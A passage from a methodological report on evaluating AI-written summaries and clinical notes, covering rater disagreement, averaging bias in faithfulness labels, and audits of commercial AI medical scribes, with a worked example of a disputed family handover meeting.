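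In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 AI notes on five-point scales. Their scores for internal consistency matched on 87% of notes and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. When they scored freedom from invented content, 75% of scores matched and kappa was 0. Most notes probably scored near the top of the scale. If so, the evaluators may be competent, but these scores don't show whether they would recognise an invented statement.

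### How much professionals disagree

Professional experience does not guarantee agreement. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two members of staff scored nearly every note on nine qualities, for a total between 9 and 45. The two totals had a correlation of 0.07, so one score was almost no help in predicting the other. One note got 18 from one rater and 41 from the other.

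These raters were untrained and worked in different pairs, and some were much stricter than others, which would have lowered the correlation. They agreed 88% of the time on a yes-or-no question about whether they could treat the patient using only the note, but more than 90% of their answers were yes, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement. One rater, who had not been at the consultations and had nothing to check the notes against, gave every note 4 out of 5 for accuracy.

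Specialists applying the same written guidelines can disagree too. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit by Misrai and colleagues of 124 urology consultations. An AI auditor flagged possible problems, and three academic urologists decided which flags were meaningful. The urologists worked from the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's answers served as the standard.

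The same problem appears with larger samples. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of physicians independently rated the care in 1,387 cases. They agreed on 66% to 78% of ratings, depending on whether they were judging the history, investigations, diagnosis or treatment. Chance-corrected agreement on whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29.

Disagreement also varies with the question. Two clinicians in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) scored AI triage tools from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities. Their scores matched 90% of the time for medical jargon but only 25% of the time for diagnostic accuracy. Overall, 49% of scores matched exactly and 89% were within a point. Counting scores within a point as agreement is common but generous. Two people scoring at random, with each score equally likely, would be within a point of each other 44% of the time, and raters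 who avoid the ends of the scale would be within a point by chance even more often.

### Different methods find different errors

Even raters who agree may have missed the same errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 96 AI summaries of 32 short stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Freelancers hired through Upwork judged 64% faithful, and the researchers fewer still.

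The researchers then compared three methods. In one, three freelancers labelled every sentence and explained each failure, and a summary counted as faulty if at least two of them failed the same sentence. In another, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and discussed them until they agreed. In the last, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and three new freelancers decided whether each was real. The team merged the results into a final list of 60 faulty summaries.

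| Method | Faulty summaries found | Sound summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers label each sentence | 35 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
| Researchers label whole summaries and discuss | 43 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
| Freelancers judge GPT-4's suggestions | 50 of 60 | 15 of 36 |

The first two methods were bound to show zero false alarms, because the team accepted every failure they found and filtered only those from the third. The finding that each method missed real errors is more secure. Two faulty summaries were found only through the sentence labels, four only through the researchers' discussion, and six only through GPT-4's suggestions. One of those six said that a man had rejected and insulted a woman, but in the story it was his husband who insulted her.

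High agreement among raters can mean that they are right, or that the same errors are easy for all of them to overlook. The freelancers who labelled sentences had a high agreement coefficient, 0.85, but missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. The researchers found more of the faulty summaries, although at first they had all agreed on only 46% of summaries.

Subbiah and colleagues recommend sentence labels when false alarms are the greater concern, and model suggestions, checked by a person, when missed errors are. For notes of disputed meetings, it makes sense to use both, with raters labeling sentences before they see the model's suggestions. Raters who see the suggestions first will tend to accept them, as the freelancers did and as Fraser's listeners did with the invented bank account.

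### Averaging bias

*Averaging Bias* is the source of the earlier finding that people who give a summary a single label often ignore the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence fails the whole summary. The paper tested for this indirectly.

Each sentence scores 1 if it is faithful and 0 if it is not. The strict rule gives a summary its lowest sentence score, and averaging gives it the mean, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence gets 0 by the strict rule and 0.67 by averaging. The benchmarks contain no sentence labels, so the researchers had five open language models label the sentences. They then calculated how well the lowest score and the mean each correlated with the human label.

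If people followed the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the human label would always equal the lowest score. The label's correlation with the lowest score would then be 1, and its correlation with the mean score would be smaller. So if the label correlates at least as strongly with the mean as with the lowest score, people are not following the strict rule.

Mistakes by the models complicate this, because one wrong flag changes the lowest score from 1 to 0 but barely moves the mean. The researchers therefore calculated how many mistakes the test can tolerate. On two benchmarks, AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-Other, the models' error rates had to stay below 17.5% and 32.2%. On the other two, any rate below 50% was acceptable. The researchers hand-labelled 100 summaries and found that every model's error rate was within its limit.

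| Benchmark | Models for which the mean fits better | Correlation with lowest score / mean (largest model) | Human-passed summaries with a sentence all five models failed | Such sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
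| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The small gaps on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't rule out that many of their labels came from averaging. In a simulation, the gap on AggreFact-CNN was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

HaluEval provides the best evidence. It has 20,000 summaries, and 40% of those checked by hand mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences. The two rules differ only on mixed summaries like these. Some of HaluEval's errors are stray website text, though, which a rater might reasonably ignore. AggreFact-Other provides much weaker evidence than its 40% suggests. More than half of its hand-checked sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear, which left 28. The worst model got eight of those wrong, and two more mistakes would have put it over the limit. Only 4% of the hand-checked summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences.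 The researchers did all the manual checking themselves, although with the models' answers and the original labels hidden.

The test shows that people don't apply the strict rule, but it doesn't show that they average instead. A rater who tried to be strict but overlooked half of all errors would also pass a summary with one error more often than one with three. The *STORYSUMM* results suggest that overlooking errors is a large part of the problem. Either way, raters should label each sentence, and a program should apply the rule.

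The study's evidence about errors hidden inside single sentences is weaker. On TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries with human labels for each sentence, the mean of the claim scores fitted those labels better for all five models. A manual check of ten sentences that people had passed but the models had flagged confirmed only four errors, so the models were often too strict. In one of the four, the summary said that a city would provide land for housing, when the source contained only a recommendation to approve the terms.

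Applied to the handover summary, the two rules give:

| Version | Faithful sentences | Strict rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, on the more serious reading of "all of it" | 1 of 4 | Fail | 0.25 |
| As written, on the milder reading | 2 of 4 | Fail | 0.50 |
| With everything corrected except "for an hour" | 3 of 4 | Fail | 0.75 |

In the simulation, a rater who averages over sentences passes any summary with at least half its sentences right. That rater would pass the original summary on the milder reading, and also the corrected version, even though it still presents Dana's allegation as fact.

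The strict rule also fails notes over minor errors. If each claim in a 40-claim note has a 98% chance of being right, 55% of notes will fail, some of them for something like a wrong room number. For disputed conversations, a better rule is to fail any summary that misrepresents a contested point or omits something that bears on someone's safety, and to report the average for everything else.

### Which disagreements to resolve

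Abou Mrad and colleagues use the criterion to decide whether a disagreement between raters is a mistake or a finding. A note either kept the instruction to seek emergency care or it didn't, so if two clinicians disagree about that, one of them is wrong and someone should settle it. But clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and the evaluator should keep that disagreement.

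Raters can also disagree because the question is a poor one. When Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of reviewers whether a planted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, the pairs agreed on 69% of answers. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, which may change how far a doctor trusts an answer without changing the treatment. Agreement rose to 84% when those four types were excluded, because the question suited the remaining errors better.

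Two raters might disagree about the handover summary in all of these ways:

| Words | Rater A | Rater B | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for an hour" | Supported (turn 1) | Unattributed (turn 2) | A overlooked Luis's answer | Correct A's label |
| "Dana is worried" | Supported | Fabricated | The guidelines don't cover inferences about feelings | Add a rule and label again |
| "and apologised" | Supported | Unattributed | The parents dispute whether "sorry" was an apology | Keep both labels |
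| "finds the handovers too much" | Supported | Contradicting | "All of it" has two readings | Keep both labels and act on the worse |

The evaluator can't tell from the labels alone why raters disagreed, so each rater should cite the turns they relied on. The evaluator can then show rater A the turns that rater B cited, and vice versa, and ask both to reconsider in writing. If A changes the label after seeing a turn that B cited, the disagreement came from a mistake. If neither changes after seeing all the evidence, the disagreement probably comes from the conversation or the guidelines. Asking for written answers before any discussion makes it harder for a senior or confident rater to win by persistence. The evaluator should save the original labels, because agreement calculated after discussion is inflated.

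### Adjudicating, keeping every label or reporting by group

In adjudication, another person or panel decides which label is right. It suits disagreements caused by mistakes, and a report needs it wherever readers expect one answer. How the panel chooses its cases affects the result. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists disagreed so much about errors that the three most senior ones reread every case that anyone had flagged as critical and took a majority vote. Rereading only flagged cases can remove false alarms but can't find a critical error that everyone missed, so the measured error rate can only fall. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of cases on which the raters agreed.

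A majority vote is a poor way to settle an ambiguous remark. Suppose ten raters read Luis's "all of it", and six think he may have meant his life while four think he meant the arrangements for the boy. A vote produces the label "contradicting" and discards the other four judgments. If the numbers were reversed, it would discard the judgments of four people who thought he might be in danger. Keeping the distribution of labels preserves both readings. It also gives an LLM judge a fairer test, since a judge that expresses certainty either way is wrong about how people understand the remark.

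A small group of raters gives only a rough distribution. With three raters, the only possible splits are 3–0 and 2–1. Even with ten, a 6–4 split is compatible with anything from about 31% to 83% of similar raters choosing the first reading. A distribution also mixes mistakes with honest differences unless the evaluator removes the mistakes first. Few teams can afford ten raters for every sentence, but most could afford them for the handful of remarks on which the first two raters disagree.

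Reporting by group is useful when the raters have different jobs. If eight of ten social workers pass a summary but only two of ten family lawyers do, the pooled result is ten passes and ten fails, which hides the strong majority within each profession. An overall average can also hide such differences, as it may have done with the physicians and psychologists in Engan and colleagues' study. Both groups should rate the same summaries, because otherwise a difference may come from the summaries rather than the raters. The evaluator should also name the groups in advance, since with enough ways to divide 20 people, one will show a difference by chance.

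Whatever the method, the evaluator's conclusion should hold under other defensible choices of labels. If one scribe beats another only when "and apologised" counts as supported, the evaluation has not shown that the first scribe is better. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend reporting an LLM judge's results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they didn't. A judge that disagrees with the clinicians when they agreed with each other is probably wrong, but when they didn't, its answer only has to fall within the range of theirs.

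### Who should rate a dispute

A neutral expert is the right person to compare a summary with the record. The expert should have no connection with either parent or the vendor. The worker who ran the meeting is not neutral, because they have probably already approved the note. An expert who is neutral between the parents may still be biased about note-taking. A social worker, for example, may think it normal to leave out a denial, for the same reasons that colleagues do, so at least one rater should come from another field, such as family law. One expert is too few in any case, given what happened with the urologists.

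The eventual reader, such as the worker's manager or a judge, can tell whether the summary helps them decide what to do, which the expert can't. But readers can't judge faithfulness from the summary alone, as the emergency rater who gave every note a 4 for accuracy understood. They should be used in the reading test for slant.

Most evaluations don't use the people in the conversation as raters. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, the researcher Lucas Seuren warns that work on AI scribes gives little thought to patients' experiences and that patients' stories may get lost. Dana and Luis know which of their remarks mattered to them, and they may notice within seconds if a summary leaves one out.

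Dana and Luis will rate the summary in their own interest. Dana will approve of "for an hour" and Luis will not, and each may hope that complaining about the note will help them in court. This is a good reason not to let either of them score the summary, and not to average their scores. Their interests may not cancel out, because Dana may be more confident with officials or Luis may be too tired to reply.

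It is a weaker reason for not asking them at all. The evaluator can treat them as *STORYSUMM* treats a model's suggestions, as a source of possible errors that someone else must check. Each parent gets the note and a narrow question: "Is anything you said missing or wrong?" A neutral rater then looks for each complaint in the record:

| Complaint | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luis: "It leaves out that I said ten minutes" | Turn 2 | Upheld |
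| Luis: "It leaves out that I've stopped drinking" | Turn 8 | Upheld |
| Luis: "I never left him on the step" | He disputed only the time | Rejected |
| Dana: "It leaves out how he said sorry" | Turn 3 | Upheld |
| Dana: "It should say he was drunk that day" | She didn't say so | Rejected |

A self-interested complaint does no harm here because it counts only if the record supports it. A concession against a party's own interest is stronger evidence than a complaint. If Dana agrees that the note should include Luis's denial, there is little reason to dispute including it. Silence is very weak evidence, since a parent may fear annoying the council or struggle with written English.

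Unlike a neutral rater, Luis can also explain what he meant by "all of it". This later explanation is evidence of his meaning, but it may differ from what he would have said at the time, so the evaluator should record it separately and not mark the summary down for omitting it. If Luis says or gives any sign that he meant his life, the evaluator should tell someone who can help him that day. The rating form should include a contact name and phone number for this purpose before any parent sees it.

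## Auditing AI notes of medical consultations

An audit applies the earlier steps to notes from products already in use. Several teams have audited medical notes, but their error rates are hard to compare because each team used its own definition of an error. In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox and colleagues ran the same consultations through three commercial AI scribes, then tested how much of their result came from their instructions to the reviewers.

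### From 13,678 possible errors to 618

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were mock British primary care consultations and 45 were American outpatient visits, from the same two public collections as their omissions benchmark. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of them they planted details that AI scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A received each transcript and wrote two notes in different formats. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio and wrote one note each. Three notes from one consultation were lost, which left 565. No scribe had the patient's record, and the researchers do not name the products.

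They looked for errors in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated each candidate's importance, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated high or medium.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate. Both refuted 4,663 and both upheld 423.
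4. A third model decided the 812 candidates on which they disagreed, and upheld 195.

The panel upheld 618 candidates, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one of them. The 95% confidence interval is 27.0% to 35.6%. The researchers calculated it by resampling whole consultations instead of single notes, because notes of the same consultation share a transcript, and when one has an error, the others are more likely to have one too.

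The 618 findings include duplicates, because several searches could find the same error. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. A cruder method, which grouped findings with similar wording, gave between 352 and 529. The share of notes with an error is a safer figure because duplicates don't change it.

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work. A physician on the research team judged 20 of 21 findings to be real errors, and an independent clinician judged 12 of 12 to be real. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but refuted, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the panel rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker shows them. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first model had discarded as unimportant.

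The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones, and under 20% for those the researchers had written, including the ones with planted traps.

Scribes A, B and C had error rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% respectively, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them. Scribe A worked from transcripts and the others from audio. Many of the errors were invented names, sexes or calendar dates, and access to patient records might have prevented some of them. Without those errors, the overall rate falls to 24.8% and Scribe B's rate becomes slightly higher than Scribe C's.

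### Notes that change the status of what someone said

Some of the errors were inventions. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, a drug the patient might have needed urgently.

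Other errors distorted something a speaker had said. The scribe recorded a plan as something that had already happened, or a patient's report as a clinician's observation.

| In the conversation | In the note | Findings of this kind | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception still had to book a heart tracing | The clinic had done the tracing | 32 | 11 |
| The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics | The clinician prescribed both | 14 | 4 |
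| A patient described symptoms by telephone | The clinician observed them on examination | 42 | 10 |
| The clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained aspirin's risks | The clinician explained the risks at this visit | 20 | 8 |
| The clinician proposed a thumb splint, then withdrew it | The clinician applied the splint | 11 | 1 |

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still described the patient's rash under "physical examination". This is a loss of attribution, like the hour on the step in the handover summary. A later doctor will give more weight to a rash that a colleague saw than to one that a patient described over the telephone, and nothing in the note shows that the clinician did not see this one.

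The aspirin example is a change of speech act, since the note turns a question into a statement. In the wrist-brace consultation, the clinician said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", but two of the three products recorded the thumb spica splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit this failure into any published classification of scribe errors. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors in one consultation, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Any test set for disputes should include it, because people in disputes often change their account as they talk.

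### The same candidates under strict and lenient instructions

An audit's review standard is the instruction on how serious and how certain an error must be to count. Under the panel's strict standard, each model had to refute a candidate error "if at all defensible" or if the model was uncertain. It also had to reject any paraphrase, normal documentation convention or justified clinical inference, and anything clinically unimportant.

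To measure the effect of this wording, the researchers drew 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors in total. They gave those candidates to Claude Opus 5 again, with the same settings and evidence but a lenient instruction. The model now had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

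| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of upheld candidates by about 8.5. Adding the second model and the tiebreaker raised the share by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The choice of model mattered more than these additions, since GPT-5.5 would have found errors in twice as many notes as the panel did if it had done the strict review alone.

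The lenient reviewer upheld all 134 candidates that the panel had upheld, plus 889 more. The two standards therefore seem to set different thresholds on a single scale, and the experiment doesn't show which threshold is right. Two vendors could honestly report 28% and 97% for the same set of notes.

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, an earlier paper that Fox and colleagues cite, reports a similar effect. The share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

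The lenient instruction accepts less serious errors and also less certain ones, so the experiment can't show which change had the greater effect. An evaluator could compare the two effects by testing four instructions, each pairing a high or low bar for seriousness with a high or low bar for certainty. For disputed conversations, the most useful combination is a high bar for seriousness and a low one for certainty. For example, it's unclear whether Luis's "all of it" referred to his life, but an error about it could be very serious.

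### Why wrong doses survive strict review

The panel upheld some kinds of error much more often than others:

| Kind of error | Candidates | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| History written as examination | 225 | 8.0% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
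| Plans or possibilities written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A wrong dose is hard for a reviewer to defend because it can be checked directly against the transcript. A plan recorded as already done is easier to defend, because the reviewer can suppose that "ECG" is short for "ECG requested", or that the clinic did the test after the recording ended. Under the strict instruction, the reviewer resolves every such doubt in the note's favour.

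These errors can be harmful despite the findings' low survival rate. The panel upheld 46 findings about tests wrongly recorded as done or options wrongly recorded as prescriptions. A model applying a written clinical rubric graded 44 of them critical, meaning that they could plausibly change the patient's care or safety.

The differences between kinds of error mostly disappeared under the lenient instruction. In the sample, the strict panel's rates ranged from 2.8% to 30.8%, and the lenient reviewer's from 63.0% to 94.3%. The rate for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3% to 88.5%.

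Contested points fare badly under both instructions. They are open to dispute by definition, so a strict reviewer can nearly always find a defence. The strict instruction could excuse every error in the handover summary:

| Words in the summary | A defence that the strict instruction allows |
|---|---|
| "for an hour" | Notes often leave out "she said" |
| "and apologised" | Luis did say "sorry" |
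| "finds the handovers too much" | It is a reasonable inference from turns 4 to 6 |
| "Dana is worried" | It is a fair paraphrase of her complaint |
| "about his drinking" | Dana did say that he drinks |

A strict reviewer might still uphold the first error, because Luis's "Ten minutes" is plainly in the transcript. A lenient reviewer would probably uphold all five, but would also count a sentence under the wrong heading as an error, and a single total would give that error the same weight as each of the five.

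A reviewer can check in turn 8 whether the note states as fact something that another speaker denied. This is a better question than whether the note is a fair account of Luis, which is a judgement call that invites argument. Strict review upheld reports of wrong attributions about five times as often as reports of plans written as done, which suggests that even a hostile reviewer will uphold errors about who said what. For ambiguous remarks, the reviewer can ask whether the note gives only one of the readings that raters wrote down. An audit of disputed conversations should apply both questions to every contested point and report the result separately from the general error rate.

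### Three audits with nearly the same rate

Two other audits produced figures close to 31.3%, but they measured different things.

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that the physicians produced 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of their own drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and inaccurate or misattributed information from the visit in 9.3%. About 32% of the drafts were marked down for at least one problem, and 5.3% had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

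Physicians in this pilot checked the AI drafts from memory, without a recording. The review form defined an omission as information that the physician would have included without the AI, so a draft that left out a patient's objections would pass if the physician habitually leaves them out too. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the hospital asked each physician to review 20 notes and a typical physician reviewed 11.

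Taylor and colleagues also asked physicians about bias, meaning whether the note included or left out anything that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable or legally protected groups. The physicians reported it in only four drafts (1.1%). This question does not test whether the note favors one speaker, and the physician answering it is one of the speakers. If a patient says that a pain began after an operation and the surgeon says that it began before, a draft with only the surgeon's version would probably look accurate to the surgeon. An audit can detect this only if someone else compares the note with the recording, or if the patient also gets to comment.

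The other figure comes from Suki, which sells an AI scribe. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real visits. Physicians who had not been at the visits wrote comparison notes from the recordings. Two clinicians then reviewed each pair without knowing which note came from the AI. They flagged invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

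This 31% covers only invented content, whereas the other two figures cover errors of every kind. The 11-percentage-point gap between the AI and physician notes is more informative than either rate, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. That standard was a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies came from invented content. The 20% rate for physicians' notes gives reason to doubt it, since either physicians invent things in a fifth of their notes or reviewers answer yes rather easily.

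The reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, even though they found more invented details in the AI notes. Asking clinicians which notes they prefer would therefore be a poor substitute for an audit. The sample is also weak because Palm and colleagues could use only 126 of the 930 visits they screened. They excluded, among others, any recording that could identify the patient, which may have removed visits in which patients talked at length about their families or work.

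### Comparing scribes with human note-takers

The US Veterans Health Administration ran a larger comparison of AI scribes with clinicians. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five acted visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

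epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the averages for three of them, on a scale with a maximum of 50:

| Case | Clinicians | Scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure | 38.4 | 32.8 |

These quality scores can't be converted into an error rate, because a note can lose marks for poor organisation as well as for a false statement. The scale is also a version of the one on which emergency department raters barely agreed. The gap was much larger in the noisy recording, which suggests that part of the problem was speech recognition rather than summarising.

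The Hospitalist reports that only three people wrote notes for each case, so each human average is based on three notes. It also quotes Taylor Anderson, who led a separate audit of five scribes and points out that the study did not test notes after a clinician had edited them. The edited note is what normally enters the patient's record. Auditing signed notes instead of drafts measures the clinician's checking as well as the product. At Davis, physicians had changed nothing in 15% of the 960 notes for which the vendor had editing data.

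A small comparison at an Australian hospital service had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) compared 18 AI notes with the clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. One senior clinician on the project team did all the scoring, which makes this weak evidence. The human notes also came from ordinary clinics, while people in the veterans' study wrote theirs from recordings for a test. Clinicians may write better notes when the note is their only task. If so, the choice of human baseline could determine whether the AI or human notes score higher.

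The same clinician gave all 18 AI notes full marks for freedom from bias. But when Memon and colleagues surveyed staff after the trial, 16% of the 43 who replied said they had seen bias in the scribe's output, and 47% had seen invented content. These are shares of staff who had ever noticed a problem, not shares of notes. The staff's comments are more useful than the percentages, and two of them describe the scribe favouring one reading of the conversation. One clinician wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own", and another said that it emphasised the more minor problems when a patient had raised several.

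### How Ontario tested 20 products

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before approving them for health providers. It sent bidders the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 17 of the 20 approved products missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one test. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.

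These figures count products rather than notes, and the number of products with a problem in at least one test depends on how many tests are run. A product that misses something in 40% of consultations has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in two tests, and a 99% chance in ten. When the auditor counted only products with gaps in mental health information in both tests, the number fell from 17 to six. Neither number measures how often a clinic would see the problem, because two recordings are too few to represent the consultations in a province.

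Accuracy hardly affected which products won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed. The assessors did not watch the vendors produce their notes. Vendors had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor observes that they could have run the recordings several times and sent in the best result.

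The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A buyer told only that a scribe had passed the province's evaluation would not have known this.

### Why omissions are 23% of errors in one audit and 86% in another

Fox and colleagues classed 23.1% of their findings as omissions. Other teams report much higher shares. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested a general-purpose model instead of a scribe. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two products, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five, and *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), by a British team, tested seven.

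| Audit | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Experts used a list of key facts for each case | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Reviewers compared each note with a checked transcript | 83.8% |
| Biro and colleagues, first product | Doctors in training read scripts aloud, then flagged errors in the notes | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders used a list of key facts for each case | 76.3% |
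| Biro and colleagues, second product | As for the first product | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models searched, and a strict AI panel reviewed | 23.1% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the products. Biro and colleagues used the same reviewers and method for both products they tested, and the shares still differed by 29 percentage points.

The search method also affects which errors reviewers find. A list of key facts helps them find omissions more than inventions, because they can check the note for each fact but can't list in advance everything a scribe might invent. Fox and colleagues ran 11 targeted searches, only one of which was for omissions.

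The strict review panel then rejected most of the omission search's 1,284 candidates. It upheld 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the candidates for invented content. If it had upheld 24.6% of the omission candidates too, that search would have contributed about 315 findings instead of 78. Omissions would then have made up about 44% of the total, a share much closer to those in the other audits, though still lower.

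The panel also refuted an omission if the supposedly missing fact appeared anywhere in the note. GPT-5.5, one of the panel's models, re-examined 40 refuted omissions and gave this as the reason for ten of them. An auditor who expects an allergy to appear in the allergy section would have counted some of those ten as omissions.

The share of errors that are omissions also depends on what the scribe can see. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) gave a scribe video of simulated conversations about patients' medicines. It made 46 errors in 2,160 items, and only ten of those errors (22%) were omissions, presumably because it could read the labels on the packets.

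Even with perfect reviewers, the share of errors that are omissions would be a poor measure of omissions, because it also depends on the number of other errors. Suppose a product makes 20 omissions and 20 other errors in a test, and an update cuts the other errors to five. The product has improved, but the share has risen from 50% to 80%.

Counting notes avoids this problem. Taylor and colleagues found an omission in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues in 15.4%, with an interval from 12.0% to 19.0%. The two teams worked so differently that the agreement may be a coincidence, but both figures measure the share of notes with an omission.

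Neither measure accounts for harm. In the British audit, four doctors rated each error's severity from 1 to 5. An average of 4 or more went to 5.3% of omissions, compared with 18.8% of inventions. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of these severe errors.

### What an audit report must state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that no official standard sets out how to calculate this rate. A report on any AI notes, medical or not, therefore has to give readers enough information to interpret the rate themselves.

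**Source record.** The report should say what record the reviewers compared the notes with and what language it was in. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them and the other repeated 12. They repeated nearly all the errors made in interpreting the patients but few of those made in interpreting the clinicians, probably because the audio included the clinicians' own English. An auditor with a transcript of only the English would have judged the repeated errors faithful.

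Readers of an audit need to know who chose the conversations and how many were difficult, because an audit made up of clear conversations is weak evidence about disputed ones. Draper and colleagues found a median of five errors per note in a consultation about a rash, where the clinician was unsure of the diagnosis, and none in one about headaches, where the clinician was sure. Some of their recordings also contained answers like "no, no, no, no, yes".

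**Review standard.** The report should include the full review instruction and name the reviewers, including the version of any model. It should also give the error rate under a second instruction that is stricter or more lenient, at least for a sample. These requirements apply to human reviewers too. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

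Auditors should state the denominator of each rate they report, which could be notes, errors, products or staff. For disputed conversations, they should also report the share of contested points that the notes misreported.

To compare AI notes with clinicians' notes, the same reviewers should judge both by the same standard. Fox and colleagues have no such comparison. They found an upheld error in 43.4% of the AI notes of the British consultations, and their separate audit of clinicians' notes from that collection found a material discrepancy in every one. The two audits used different instructions, so these results don't show that AI scribes are more accurate than clinicians.

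The confidence interval should account for notes that share a conversation, a family or a clinician. In the review experiment, 115 notes gave a rate of 27.8%, with an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

An audit of meetings like Dana and Luis's could report all six in a short table. The figures here are invented:

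| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source record | Independent transcripts, checked against audio; two listeners for disputed passages |
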